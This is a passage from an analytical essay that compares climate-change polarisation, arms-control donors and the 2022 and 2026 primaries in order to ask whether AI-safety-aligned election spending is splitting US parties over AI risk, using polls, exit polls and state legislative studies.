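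Opposition in Congress to a particular climate policy came before the public split along party lines. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution that set conditions for any climate treaty, and the agreement reached in Kyoto did not meet them. According to *Conservative Movement's Impact on Climate Change Policy*, polls in 1998 still found a strong majority of the public in favour of ratifying the treaty. Democrats had voted for the resolution too, so the argument at that stage was about costs and which countries would have to act, and the parties had not yet taken opposite sides on whether the problem was real.

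### The fight over cap and trade

In 2008, the parties might still have reached a deal on climate change. John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee, supported cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Newt Gingrich, who had led the Republicans to victory in the 1994 congressional elections, joined Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, in a television advertisement that called for climate action and was funded by Gore's advocacy group.

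In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour. Opponents called it "cap and tax". The Senate gave up on its version the following summer without a vote, and Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a wide margin.

At about the same time, the share of Americans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell from 61 percent in 2008 to 50 percent in 2010. Brulle and Jenkins found in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* that worry began to ease earlier, in late 2007, and plummeted in 2008, as Congress debated comprehensive legislation. A severe recession began in those months, which may also explain why people worried less about the climate, but it doesn't as easily explain why Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

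A bill also gave conservatives something definite to oppose. McCright and Dunlap expected conservatives to question climate science partly because the remedy was government intervention in markets, and perhaps a binding international treaty. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar divisions opening in people's concern about other environmental problems, most of which had no advocate like Gore. Some of the widening on climate was therefore partisan sorting, the general tendency of opinions to line up with party membership, and would probably have happened whoever spoke about the climate.

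### Whose election money, and when

In January 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies and unions could spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they didn't coordinate with candidates. A lower court's decision in March led to the first super PACs. Both came too late to have caused the 30-point widening between 2001 and 2010, because Gallup did the interviews for the last of McCright and Dunlap's polls in early March 2010.

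Fossil-fuel donors were influencing elections before then. Employees and PACs of oil and gas companies had favoured Republicans for decades. Business groups had also paid for advertisements during the 1997 debate, though these were about the treaty, not candidates. In 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a 501(c)(4) group that the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch helped found, began asking politicians to sign a pledge against any climate legislation that would raise government revenue. More than 400 officeholders had signed by 2013, including most of the Republicans who first entered the House after the 2010 election.

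The pledge made compromise politically risky, even though it didn't require anyone to deny the science. A Republican who broke it could expect a well-funded primary opponent, and after *Citizens United* that threat was more believable. In this way, election money could have changed what party leaders said and, through them, what voters thought. According to the Breakthrough Institute essay, over 40 percent of Republican messages were "anti-climate" in Barack Obama's second term. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of less than 20 percent under Bush, because it includes opposition to climate policy as well as doubts about the science. The essay still describes a notable shift and links it to the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of those years. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, had expected the split to intensify after conservatives'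 victories in the 2010 midterms.

Large-scale spending on the other side came later. Tom Steyer, who made his fortune running the hedge fund Farallon Capital, founded NextGen Climate in 2013 and spent about $74 million of his own money on the 2014 midterms, more than any other disclosed donor. NextGen concentrated on four Senate races and three races for governor, backing the Democrat in each, and three of the seven won. Steyer spent about $90 million more in 2016. Like Anthropic, he had to answer questions about his motives, because reporters found that Farallon had invested heavily in coal while he ran it.

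The division was already 41 points wide when Steyer was still running a hedge fund, so he can't have started it. Merkley and Stecula's results can't be evidence against him either, because their data stop in the year of his first midterm campaign. Steyer was not the first environmental donor. The League of Conservation Voters has campaigned for and against candidates since 1970, mostly on the Democratic side, but after 27 years the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on whether the world was warming was only 4 points.

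It is harder to tell whether Steyer made the division worse, and there seems to be no study that isolates his effect. Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of Republicans attributed warming to human activity in 2026, the same share as in 2016. The gap in worry widened a great deal after 2016, but mostly because Democrats became more worried. According to Gallup, the average share who were worried rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 4 among Republicans, from 15 percent to 11. Critics of spending would predict the opposite, that the gap would widen mostly because the donor's opponents moved away from him. But this is only weak evidence that Steyer's spending did no harm, because few Republicans were worried about the climate by 2014, so he had little trust left to lose among them. The polls also couldn't detect whether his money made it harder for Republicans to come back to the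 issue.

### The Council for a Livable World

Half a century earlier, a group of scientists tried something closer to the AI donors' approach. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, had helped write Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In 1962 he founded what became the Council for a Livable World to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He asked supporters to give 2 percent of their income, much of it to candidates for the Senate, which votes on treaties.

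The Council looked for sparsely populated states, where a small sum could make a large difference. In its first year it raised roughly $20,000, or a little over $200,000 in today's money, for George McGovern in South Dakota. He won by 597 votes, so the Council could plausibly claim to have put him in the Senate. It has supported candidates ever since, mostly Democrats but also some Republicans who favoured arms control.

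No survey seems to have measured whether this reduced trust in scientists, so the evidence is indirect. In the 1980s, after two decades of the Council's fundraising, Republicans were still more confident in scientists than Democrats were. Arms control didn't immediately become a party issue either. In 1963 the Senate approved a treaty banning most nuclear tests by 80 votes to 19, with 25 of the 33 Republicans in favour. The parties eventually divided, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a complete test ban, with only four Republicans supporting it. But that was 37 years after the McGovern race, and much else had happened in between.

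The Council may have done little harm because hardly anyone noticed it. Its supporters gave money to candidates, who spent it as they liked, and no television advertisement carried Szilard's name. As with *Nature*'s endorsement, people could lose trust in him only over a political act they had heard about. Everyone also knew already that hydrogen bombs existed and could destroy cities, so Szilard didn't need voters to trust him about the danger. The dispute was about what to do. Someone who warns that a future AI system could escape human control is asking listeners to believe that the danger exists, so losing their trust does more damage.

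### What carries over to AI

In 1997, the people who knew least about global warming split along party lines in less than five months, with no election going on. Most voters know about as little about AI alignment, and the disputes between experts are harder for them to follow. If a well-known politician made AI catastrophe a signature cause, as Gore did with climate change, the parties could divide just as quickly, whatever the super PACs did. Broad agreement in Congress wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but it had passed a climate resolution by a similar margin five months before Kyoto.

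Scientists are less united about AI than they were about climate change. Whitehouse could cite every major scientific society, but when an advocate of AI safety cites Hinton, an opponent will cite LeCun. A conservative who doubts AI catastrophe therefore doesn't need industry-funded dissenters to justify his doubt, but he also has less reason to feel that scientists as a group have joined the other side.

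Oil producers shared an interest in playing down the danger of climate change and were already allied with the Republican Party, whereas AI companies and their backers are funding both sides of the fight over regulation. Conservatives who distrust large technology companies can find them on both sides, which makes it harder for either party to treat the whole industry as an ally or an enemy. The conservative objection to government intervention also applies to AI, and it would be stronger against an international agreement to slow development than against a law requiring companies to publish safety tests.

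Unlike NextGen's, Public First's money has gone to candidates in both parties, and that may be the most useful difference between the two groups. This spending gives some Republican politicians a reason to speak about AI safety, and Merkley and Stecula's evidence suggests that Republican voters need to hear about the issue from Republicans. However, most of the money Public First reported spending went to Democrats.

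The least reassuring difference is timing. Steyer began spending after climate change had mostly become a party issue, so his record can't show what happens when large donors arrive first. Public First and Leading the Future both began spending before most voters had a settled opinion about AI catastrophe. The nearest precedent for spending that early is the fossil-fuel industry's. It funded think tanks and advertisements years before *Citizens United*, and it also funded a pledge that politicians signed before many of their voters had made up their minds.

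## Whether AI risk is dividing the American parties

By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In a September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The partisan gap over climate change is roughly twice as wide, but it started small too. If safety-aligned spending helped open the gap on AI, it has probably led some Republicans who have never heard of Public First to see warnings about catastrophe as a Democratic cause and so find them less credible.

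It is hard to test whether AI risk is dividing the parties because pollsters rarely ask about catastrophe. They ask about jobs, the pace of development and, above all in 2026, data centres. A voter can oppose a data centre near her house for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

### What turns a new issue into a party issue

In 2019, Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed a law letting the public inspect the workings of software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The law made no exception for trade secrets. Two years later, Colorado's legislature split along party lines over a law on AI in insurance pricing. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) compares these laws with two others passed between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four partisan triggers, which are features of a debate that can set the parties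 against each other.

Supporters of the Idaho bill first defined the problem as possible racial bias in the software, which opponents disputed. The bill's Republican sponsor then shifted to transparency, arguing that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Lawmakers dropped a requirement that the tools be free of bias, and the bill passed easily. The parties seem to agree more easily about a new problem, such as secret software, than about one they already fight over, such as racism.

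In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring companies to tell applicants and get their consent if they used AI to assess video interviews. Under a 2021 amendment, employers that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it.

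When Colorado debated a bill on insurance pricing, ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, the state considered a bill to limit facial recognition in policing and public schools. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. It won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had, including some from that bill's vocal opponents.

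The last trigger is the policy area an issue is attached to, which Jacobson and colleagues call a subsystem. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators didn't debate it purely as a crime bill, which would have set off a familiar partisan fight. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when people attach an issue to the area where the politics are most favorable.

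The two Colorado bills differed in all four respects, so comparing them can't show which trigger mattered most. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law. A bill that died because the parties disagreed about it would have been better evidence of what divides them.

The Idaho case complicates the argument about regulatory capture because it shows that an ally with a financial interest can help keep an issue bipartisan, even if its support makes the case for regulation less believable. One of the bill's strongest supporters was the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. The software threatened their business because it could lead courts to release more defendants without bail. These companies were bootleggers in Yandle's terms, but their support made it easier for Republicans to vote for regulation.

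Under this framework, some features of AI catastrophe make it less likely to divide the parties. The danger is new, neither party has a long-standing position on it, and many of the best-known people warning about it are academics. Requiring companies to publish safety tests resembles the light rules that both parties accepted in Idaho and Illinois. A federal regulator with the power to block models would be much more likely to divide them.

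Donations could also change how legislators see the academics. A legislator is unlikely to see a professor who testifies about AI safety as neutral if she helped fund his opponent. Jacobson and colleagues didn't study campaign donations, but they list better-coordinated lobbying among the reasons that bipartisan agreement on AI has become harder since 2022.

### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

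In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues also emailed a survey to all 7,355 US state legislators. Only 129 offices (slightly less than 2 percent) responded, though they came from 44 states. About 65 percent of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. The table shows some of the answers as percentages of each party's respondents.

| What legislators said | Democrats | Republicans |
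|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| They would support privacy legislation | 70 | 61 |
| They prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67 | 38 |
| Risks outweigh benefits for personalised recommendations, such as on social media | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits for labour automation | 30 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits for police use | 51 | 18 |
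| Risks outweigh benefits for autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

The parties were close on whether AI was risky in general, but much further apart on its use by police and the military and on what government should do. Republicans were about 31 points less likely to want the government to build its own expertise in AI. Almost everyone, 96 percent, supported managing AI carefully, but that commits a legislator to very little. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on light rules may be a "pseudo-consensus" in which Republicans hope to prevent stronger rules and Democrats hope to add them later.

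The survey was also too small to establish that the parties agreed. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, it had a good chance of detecting only gaps of about 25 points or more. Many of the gaps in 2026 polls of the public were smaller than that, so legislators could have been just as divided in 2021 without the survey showing it.

Legislators also ranked whom they would listen to on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. Republican legislators might therefore have been fairly open to a warning from an AI company, and both parties to one from a university. But the legislators answered before the release of ChatGPT, the 2023 statement on extinction and the creation of either AI network, so their answers reflect the parties' initial views better than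 their current ones.

### Concern, safety rules and data centres

Democrats haven't always been the more worried party. Jacobson and colleagues cite a survey published in 2019 by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. Party made no significant difference to how important respondents thought it was to govern AI.

The best evidence of change since 2023 comes from a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. It found that 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats, 11 among independents and 13 among liberals. Fox did not single out Republicans for a large increase. If each party made up about two-fifths of the sample, worry among Republicans rose by only about 2 points, which would have widened the partisan gap by about 8 points. The gap may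 well have grown, but the sample is too small to be sure, because the margin of error on each party's change is about 7 points.

Eight in ten voters in the Fox poll wanted AI developed carefully to manage potential risks, even when the alternative was moving fast to stay ahead of China. A majority of every group agreed, though Democrats were more cautious than Republicans.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Overall, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

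People can worry about the speed of AI development for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. A truck driver told reporters that he feared self-driving trucks would take his job, although he also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expected AI to help or harm. Many expected it to harm consumers and replace workers, and these beliefs already matched people's political preferences. A divide over jobs could make AI a party issue even if neither party had a position on extinction.

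The parties seem closer on safety rules. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), a consultancy's summary of several pre-election polls, reports a 12-point gap between the parties on whether companies should have to pass a safety review before releasing a new model. That question is much closer to what Public First wants.

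Opposition to data centres crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. Survey researchers writing in The Conversation (2026) polled 1,000 adults in August and found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. When they asked people to explain, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent higher utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, and most of the other reasons would apply equally to a large factory.

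| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | Ortutay and Sanders |
| They oppose data centres in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 | The Conversation |
| They support a national pause on building data centres | 66% | 55% | 11 | Penta Group |
| Government should require a safety review before a model's release | Not given | Not given | 12 | Penta Group |
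| They trust government to regulate AI | Not given | Not given | 13 | Penta Group |
| They worry about losing their own job | Not given | Not given | 14 | Penta Group |

Penta Group argues that the parties largely agree on physical questions, such as where to put a data centre, but disagree more on abstract ones, such as how far to trust the government. Its figures barely support this, since the gaps between the parties range only from 11 to 14 points and come from different pollsters. The larger gaps in August and September aren't evidence of a sudden split either, because those polls asked different questions. Even the two questions about data centres differ, since someone may oppose a data centre in her own town without supporting a national pause.

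### What the exit polls measured

CNN's exit poll found that 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Voters who called them crucial backed Democrats by 66 percent to 31. This result comes closest to suggesting that AI had become mainly a Democratic concern by November.

The question's wording makes it much less informative about AI risk, because a voter who feared losing control of AI and one who feared a higher electricity bill could both answer that the issue was crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that the issue was a major factor for more than half of voters, but described it as "AI data centers".

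The vote split doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so loyal Democrats had reason to call the issue crucial even if they would have voted the same way anyway. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" in its wider analysis and also stressed the cost of living. In August, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48 percent to 25, according to The Conversation. The link between opposing data centres and favouring Democrats remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but dislike of Trump could still explain some of it.

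CBS News found that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, but that these opponents still voted predominantly for Republicans. At least among Republicans, then, views on data centres were a poor guide to how people voted.

In an October NBC News poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. This is consistent with the exit polls, because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Reason is a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, but its article still argues that they mattered a great deal in the election, partly because anger about them added to anger about prices.

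It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Those Democrats may also have been running in harder races, in which case the advertisements might have helped them.

NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, while CBS News said only that most did. Published percentages for this question vary, but the outlets didn't run rival surveys. According to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), the firm SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations. In 2025, CBS News listed ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC among the firm's clients for that year's elections.

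Pollsters adjust the results as officials count more votes, so an election-night article can differ from a page updated a week later. The 0.6-point margin of error that NPR gives applies to the whole sample, so figures for smaller groups are less certain. Reports from several outlets that most voters expect harm amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

Figures from other polls differ for more substantial reasons. The exit poll covered people who voted, whereas AP-NORC interviewed adults in general. Fox News asked how worried people were, and AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development. Someone who thinks AI will do more good than harm can still be very worried about it, or want it to develop more slowly. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres nearby, but this doesn't show whether fear of AI made them oppose the data centres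 or a dispute over a data centre made them distrust AI.

### Which party people trust with AI

In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats trusted their own party with AI. We would expect most to do so if AI had become a Democratic cause. A similar share of Republicans trusted their own party, and about three in ten people in each party trusted neither. Among all adults, about four in ten trusted neither party, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and only about four in ten preferred one.

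Some of this is general disillusionment with both parties. Beaumont and Sanders (2026) reported in *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* that few registered voters thought either party could solve important problems. Democrats still led by 38 percent to 27 percent on the cost of living, so voters who distrust both parties can prefer one on a particular issue.

Polls differ on which party has the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. After the election, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) described a Hart Research survey that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage among battleground voters. But the Siena poll asked about AI in general, while Hart Research asked about AI data centres. Climate Power,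 which advocates action on climate change, released the Hart Research result. Voters may well have preferred Democrats on data centres but not on the rest of AI policy.

Trump's rating on AI was worse than his party's. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of it. Republicans who disapprove of Trump on AI don't necessarily trust Democrats with the issue, and many apparently trust no one with it.

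### Did safety-aligned money cause the division?

The parties began to divide over AI before Public First existed. Illinois and Colorado Republicans voted against AI laws in 2021. By September 2025, Jacobson and colleagues had finished their article, which cites growing partisan divides in public opinion about AI governance. Carson and Stewart founded Public First later that year. The December 2025 Fox poll, which showed the large rise in worry among Democrats, came two months before Anthropic's first $20 million gift.

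Public First could still have made an existing division worse, but its advertising is unlikely to have changed national opinion because so few people saw it. More than half of the network's independent expenditures supported Bores in a Democratic primary. If all the Bores money came from the Democratic arm, that arm spent only about $3.5 million on other candidates while the Republican arm spent $7.9 million, so Public First's reported spending outside the Bores race leaned Republican by about two to one.

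News coverage reached many more people than the advertisements did, and it could have given voters the impression that AI safety was a Democratic cause. The national polls described here don't measure this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people whether they had heard of the donations, or compare opinion in districts where the network spent heavily with opinion in similar districts where it didn't.

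Trump's position is a more likely cause. He opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage, and Republican voters could take this as a party cue. His administration had begun sending such cues long before the safety network started spending. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In September 2026, Trump publicly rejected a slowdown shortly before the AP-NORC interviews began. The 25-point gap on speed is what we would expect if some Republicans followed him and some Democrats reacted against him. But young people and women, who lean Democratic, were also more cautious in the December 2025 Fox poll, so part of the gap may have other causes.

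The issue of data centres reached far more voters than any AI super PAC did. Voters in 2026 decided 41 local measures, most of them to ban or restrict data centres. The side against development lost only one, according to The Conversation, or two, according to Reason, which published its count the day after the election. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Georgia won governorships long held by Republicans on platforms that included opposition to data centres. According to Reason, Trump was perhaps the only national politician to praise data centres. He said Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without them.

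This gave Democrats a popular way to attack Trump and the AI industry together. It also tied AI to electricity prices and to the environment, which the parties have fought over for decades. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, the policy area changed. But many Republican candidates moved away from Trump on the subject as election day approached, which probably kept the division smaller than his statements alone would have made it.

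Industry donors may also have helped tie the Republicans to AI companies. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave most of their money to Republicans, although Leading the Future funded candidates in both parties. The Conversation suggests that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry contributed to their losses. The donations could have made Democratic voters more suspicious of AI and Republican officeholders more reluctant to support strict rules. But Leading the Future launched only in August 2025, so it can't have started the division, and Public First didn't either.

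The dispute over preemption is older than either network. It is partly about how strictly to regulate, which state legislators already disagreed on along party lines when Jacobson and colleagues surveyed them. Penta Group wrote in July that a Republican Congress would give preemption its best chance, while a Democratic one would probably leave regulation to the states. But Republicans weren't united behind preemption, since nearly all Republican senators had joined the 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws.

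The dispute over preemption also makes the timing harder to interpret. Both networks largely grew out of it, so if the parties divided further while the networks were spending, the dispute could have caused both the spending and the division.

Politicians from the two parties were still cooperating on AI in the middle of the campaign. In June 2026, a House committee passed an AI security bill 29–0. Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican, signed a joint letter demanding that data centres disclose their energy use. Penta Group, which advises companies on politics and has an interest in telling them that lobbying can still work, concedes that such alliances could easily break up over enforcement. Idaho and Illinois legislators had agreed years earlier on light rules of the same kind as disclosure.

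The poll question closest to catastrophic risk was AP-NORC's on keeping AI under human control. Five weeks before the election, after months of spending by both networks, most Democrats and most Republicans still called it highly important. This is some evidence that the money hadn't turned the basic concern into a party position. But few people would call human control unimportant, so the question would probably miss an early split over whether AI could escape control, or over how much power a regulator should have to prevent it.

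## Two races in which the donors became an issue: Oregon 2022 and New York 2026

Most people who answered the national polls had probably never heard who was paying for election ads about AI. In two Democratic primaries, however, rival candidates and reporters told voters about the donors. In Oregon in 2022, a cryptocurrency billionaire paid to elect a candidate who wanted to prevent pandemics. In Manhattan in June 2026, both AI networks spent heavily on Alex Bores's race, one to elect him and the other to defeat him.

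Both men lost, but the money could have affected the vote, the candidates' images and the standing of their cause in different ways. A donor can lose a candidate votes without harming his cause, and the cause can suffer even if he wins.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Carrick Flynn had helped found GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and had written about policy for superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he ran for Congress on pandemic prevention. The Biden administration had published a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. Flynn's supporters, many of them effective altruists, thought one member who made the plan their top priority might get it passed.

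Most of the money behind Flynn came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruist causes. Estimates of the total range from $13 million to $14 million. A local Democratic organiser recalled that three of Flynn's ads often ran within an hour of television. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won easily with about a seventh as much spent on her behalf. Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 19 percent, roughly half Salinas's share, at a cost of over $1,000 a vote.

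The money probably won Flynn votes, since few people in the new district knew him. It may also have lost him some, but he had other disadvantages. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020 and had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections. According to the organiser, federal records showed fewer than ten contributions to his campaign from Oregonians outside his family, against more than 750 for Salinas.

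The damage to his image is clearer. Opponents and a local news outlet portrayed him as a tool of the crypto industry, although he seems to have had little interest in crypto. The campaign made this portrayal easier by leaving voters unsure who he was. His website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked the organiser what he had actually done.

Bankman-Fried also gave about $2 million to help another candidate that year and about $1 million to help each of four more. Their rivals called them tools of crypto too, but the charge mostly failed. One of Flynn's supporters concluded that a record in office protects a candidate from this kind of suspicion. That is plausible, but Flynn also received more than six times as much as any of the others. The supporter doubted that the amount mattered, because people don't react much more strongly to ten million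 dollars than to one, but someone who sees three ads in an hour is more likely to wonder who is paying for them.

The race does not seem to have hurt the cause of pandemic prevention. The idea isn't unpopular, and Flynn's rivals attacked his donor rather than the idea. Two national articles about effective altruism's role in the race were mostly favourable to the movement. A critic of the campaign who looked through the coverage found that biosecurity was the only one of the movement's priorities discussed, so Flynn's work on superintelligence apparently never came up. No pollster seems to have asked Oregonians how worried they were about pandemics before and after the campaign. The race is therefore poor evidence of how an AI warning would fare if opponents attacked it.

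### What Flynn's supporters concluded

Some supporters said they would make the same bet again. One assumed that the $13 million had bought a 30 percent chance of winning the primary, and that the nominee would have an 80 percent chance in November. Together, these gave a 24 percent chance of winning the seat, or about $54 million per expected seat. He thought that was a fair price for a member of Congress who would put pandemics first. He also expected other politicians to take up the issue in the hope of similar support.

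Another supporter replied that 30 percent was too high for a newcomer facing a state legislator backed by the local party. At 10 percent, the price rises to about $163 million. Neither supporter accounted for damage to the movement's reputation. If each attempt made the public a little less willing to listen to warnings about pandemics, that damage would occur whether or not the candidate won.

The supporter who wrote about records in office thought this harm was small, because the bad press about Flynn and Bankman-Fried hadn't spread to effective altruism. The critic disagreed, arguing that crypto had been an easier target and that putting up more candidates would give opponents a reason to attack the movement itself. Because only about 3 percent of effective altruists were on the political right, he also expected that winning seats would turn the movement into a faction of the Democratic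 Party and make it harder to work with Republicans. He preferred to persuade people already in Congress.

The campaign also seems to have affected how its supporters reasoned. Some took a betting market's roughly even odds for Flynn and Salinas as proof that the race would be close and that small donations could therefore decide it, though even odds can also mean that nobody knows who is ahead. A movement that asks the public to trust its estimates of unlikely disasters has more to lose from such mistakes than most campaigns do.

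FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. During the campaign, a member of the effective altruism movement had drafted a warning that, with all this money involved, one bad news story could ruin the movement's reputation, but never published it. The fraud would have hurt the movement even if Bankman-Fried had never funded a candidate, but after the Oregon race, more people knew of his connection to it. Safety-aligned groups take a similar risk when they accept a company's money, because they can't know what reporters will later find out about the company.

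### The money for and against Alex Bores

Bores, a former data scientist in his second term in the New York State Assembly, announced in October 2025 that he would run for Congress in the 12th district. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to follow safety standards and report dangerous incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill considerably before signing it that December.

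By November, Leading the Future had publicly targeted Alex Bores. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal by one of his supporters, quotes his campaign as saying that the network pledged $10 million to defeat him and that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him. The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent about $8 million.

Bores's allies spent more, but reports differ on how much. Just after the vote, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that Public First had spent roughly $13 million. NDTV Profit reported $15 million in November, which matches the Public First network's filings. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the safety-aligned super PACs, and the policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the same figure in *The Flood*. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had promised $3.5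 million to counter the attacks on Bores. Adding that and Guardrails Alliance's $285,000 to Public First's $15 million gives about $18.8 million, which may explain the $19 million figure.

The two sides also spent at different times. By one count, outside groups had spent about $12 million for and against Bores by early June, including $6.5 million for him. If these counts are comparable, about two-thirds of the money against him had been spent by then but only about a third of the money for him, so most of the safety-aligned spending came in the last two and a half weeks.

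### What voters heard about the donors

The first televised debate, on 4 June, opened with a question about protecting jobs from AI. Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, used his answer to say that he was the candidate no big AI company was backing. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Lasher accused Bores of telling voters only half the story. Lasher said that Bores complained about the company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic's million dollars or the crypto billionaire's $3.5 million. He made this accusation even though Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift in federal elections.

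Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, went further and attacked Bores's policy. He called the proposed rules "a dream come true" for tech companies, arguing that they would give the companies too much control. In City & State's *2026 congressional midterm elections* (2026), he also asked whether regulators were "in the pocket of the AI industry". Schlossberg was making the regulatory capture charge to Democratic primary voters, a very different audience from David Sacks's.

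Three of the five commercials shown during a break in the debate were about Bores. In the first, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In another, a robotic voice claimed to be the AI super PAC that Trump's megadonors had funded to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class. Each side's ads encouraged voters to distrust the other side's donors, which could easily have left some voters distrusting both.

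Think Big also attacked Bores for his years at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. One of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, helps fund Leading the Future. Bores replied that he had quit Palantir over its immigration work, according to West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at "Fiesty" Democratic Debate*. His supporter says in the appeal that the ads left out Bores's position on AI safety because Leading the Future's own position was wildly unpopular. This account is partisan, but it fits the network's habit elsewhere of running ads about whatever moved voters in a district.

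The argument over money continued at the second debate, on 9 June. PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026) reported that Bores faced the most sustained attacks. West Side Spirit's *Down to the Wire* concluded that he and Lasher had spent most of the race attacking each other over their super PAC funding and what it implied about AI and crypto.

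Catastrophic risk hardly seems to have come up. None of the articles by Izaguirre, Rogelberg and NOTUS, nor Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) or Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), mentions extinction or loss of human control. Where they explain why AI worried people, they mention jobs, children, the environment and data centres. Five articles are a small sample, and Bores may have said more about catastrophe in long interviews, such as his April appearance on Ezra Klein's podcast. But although the networks spent about $27 million on a race that began with an AI safety law, a voter could have followed most of it without hearing why anyone thought AI might kill people.

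### The vote in Manhattan

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent to Bores's 35, a margin of about 4,300 votes. Schlossberg came a distant third.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had almost won him the race. Izaguirre also thought the attacks seemed to have helped Bores. The table shows the main public polls as percentages. Democratic firms conducted all of them except Emerson College's.

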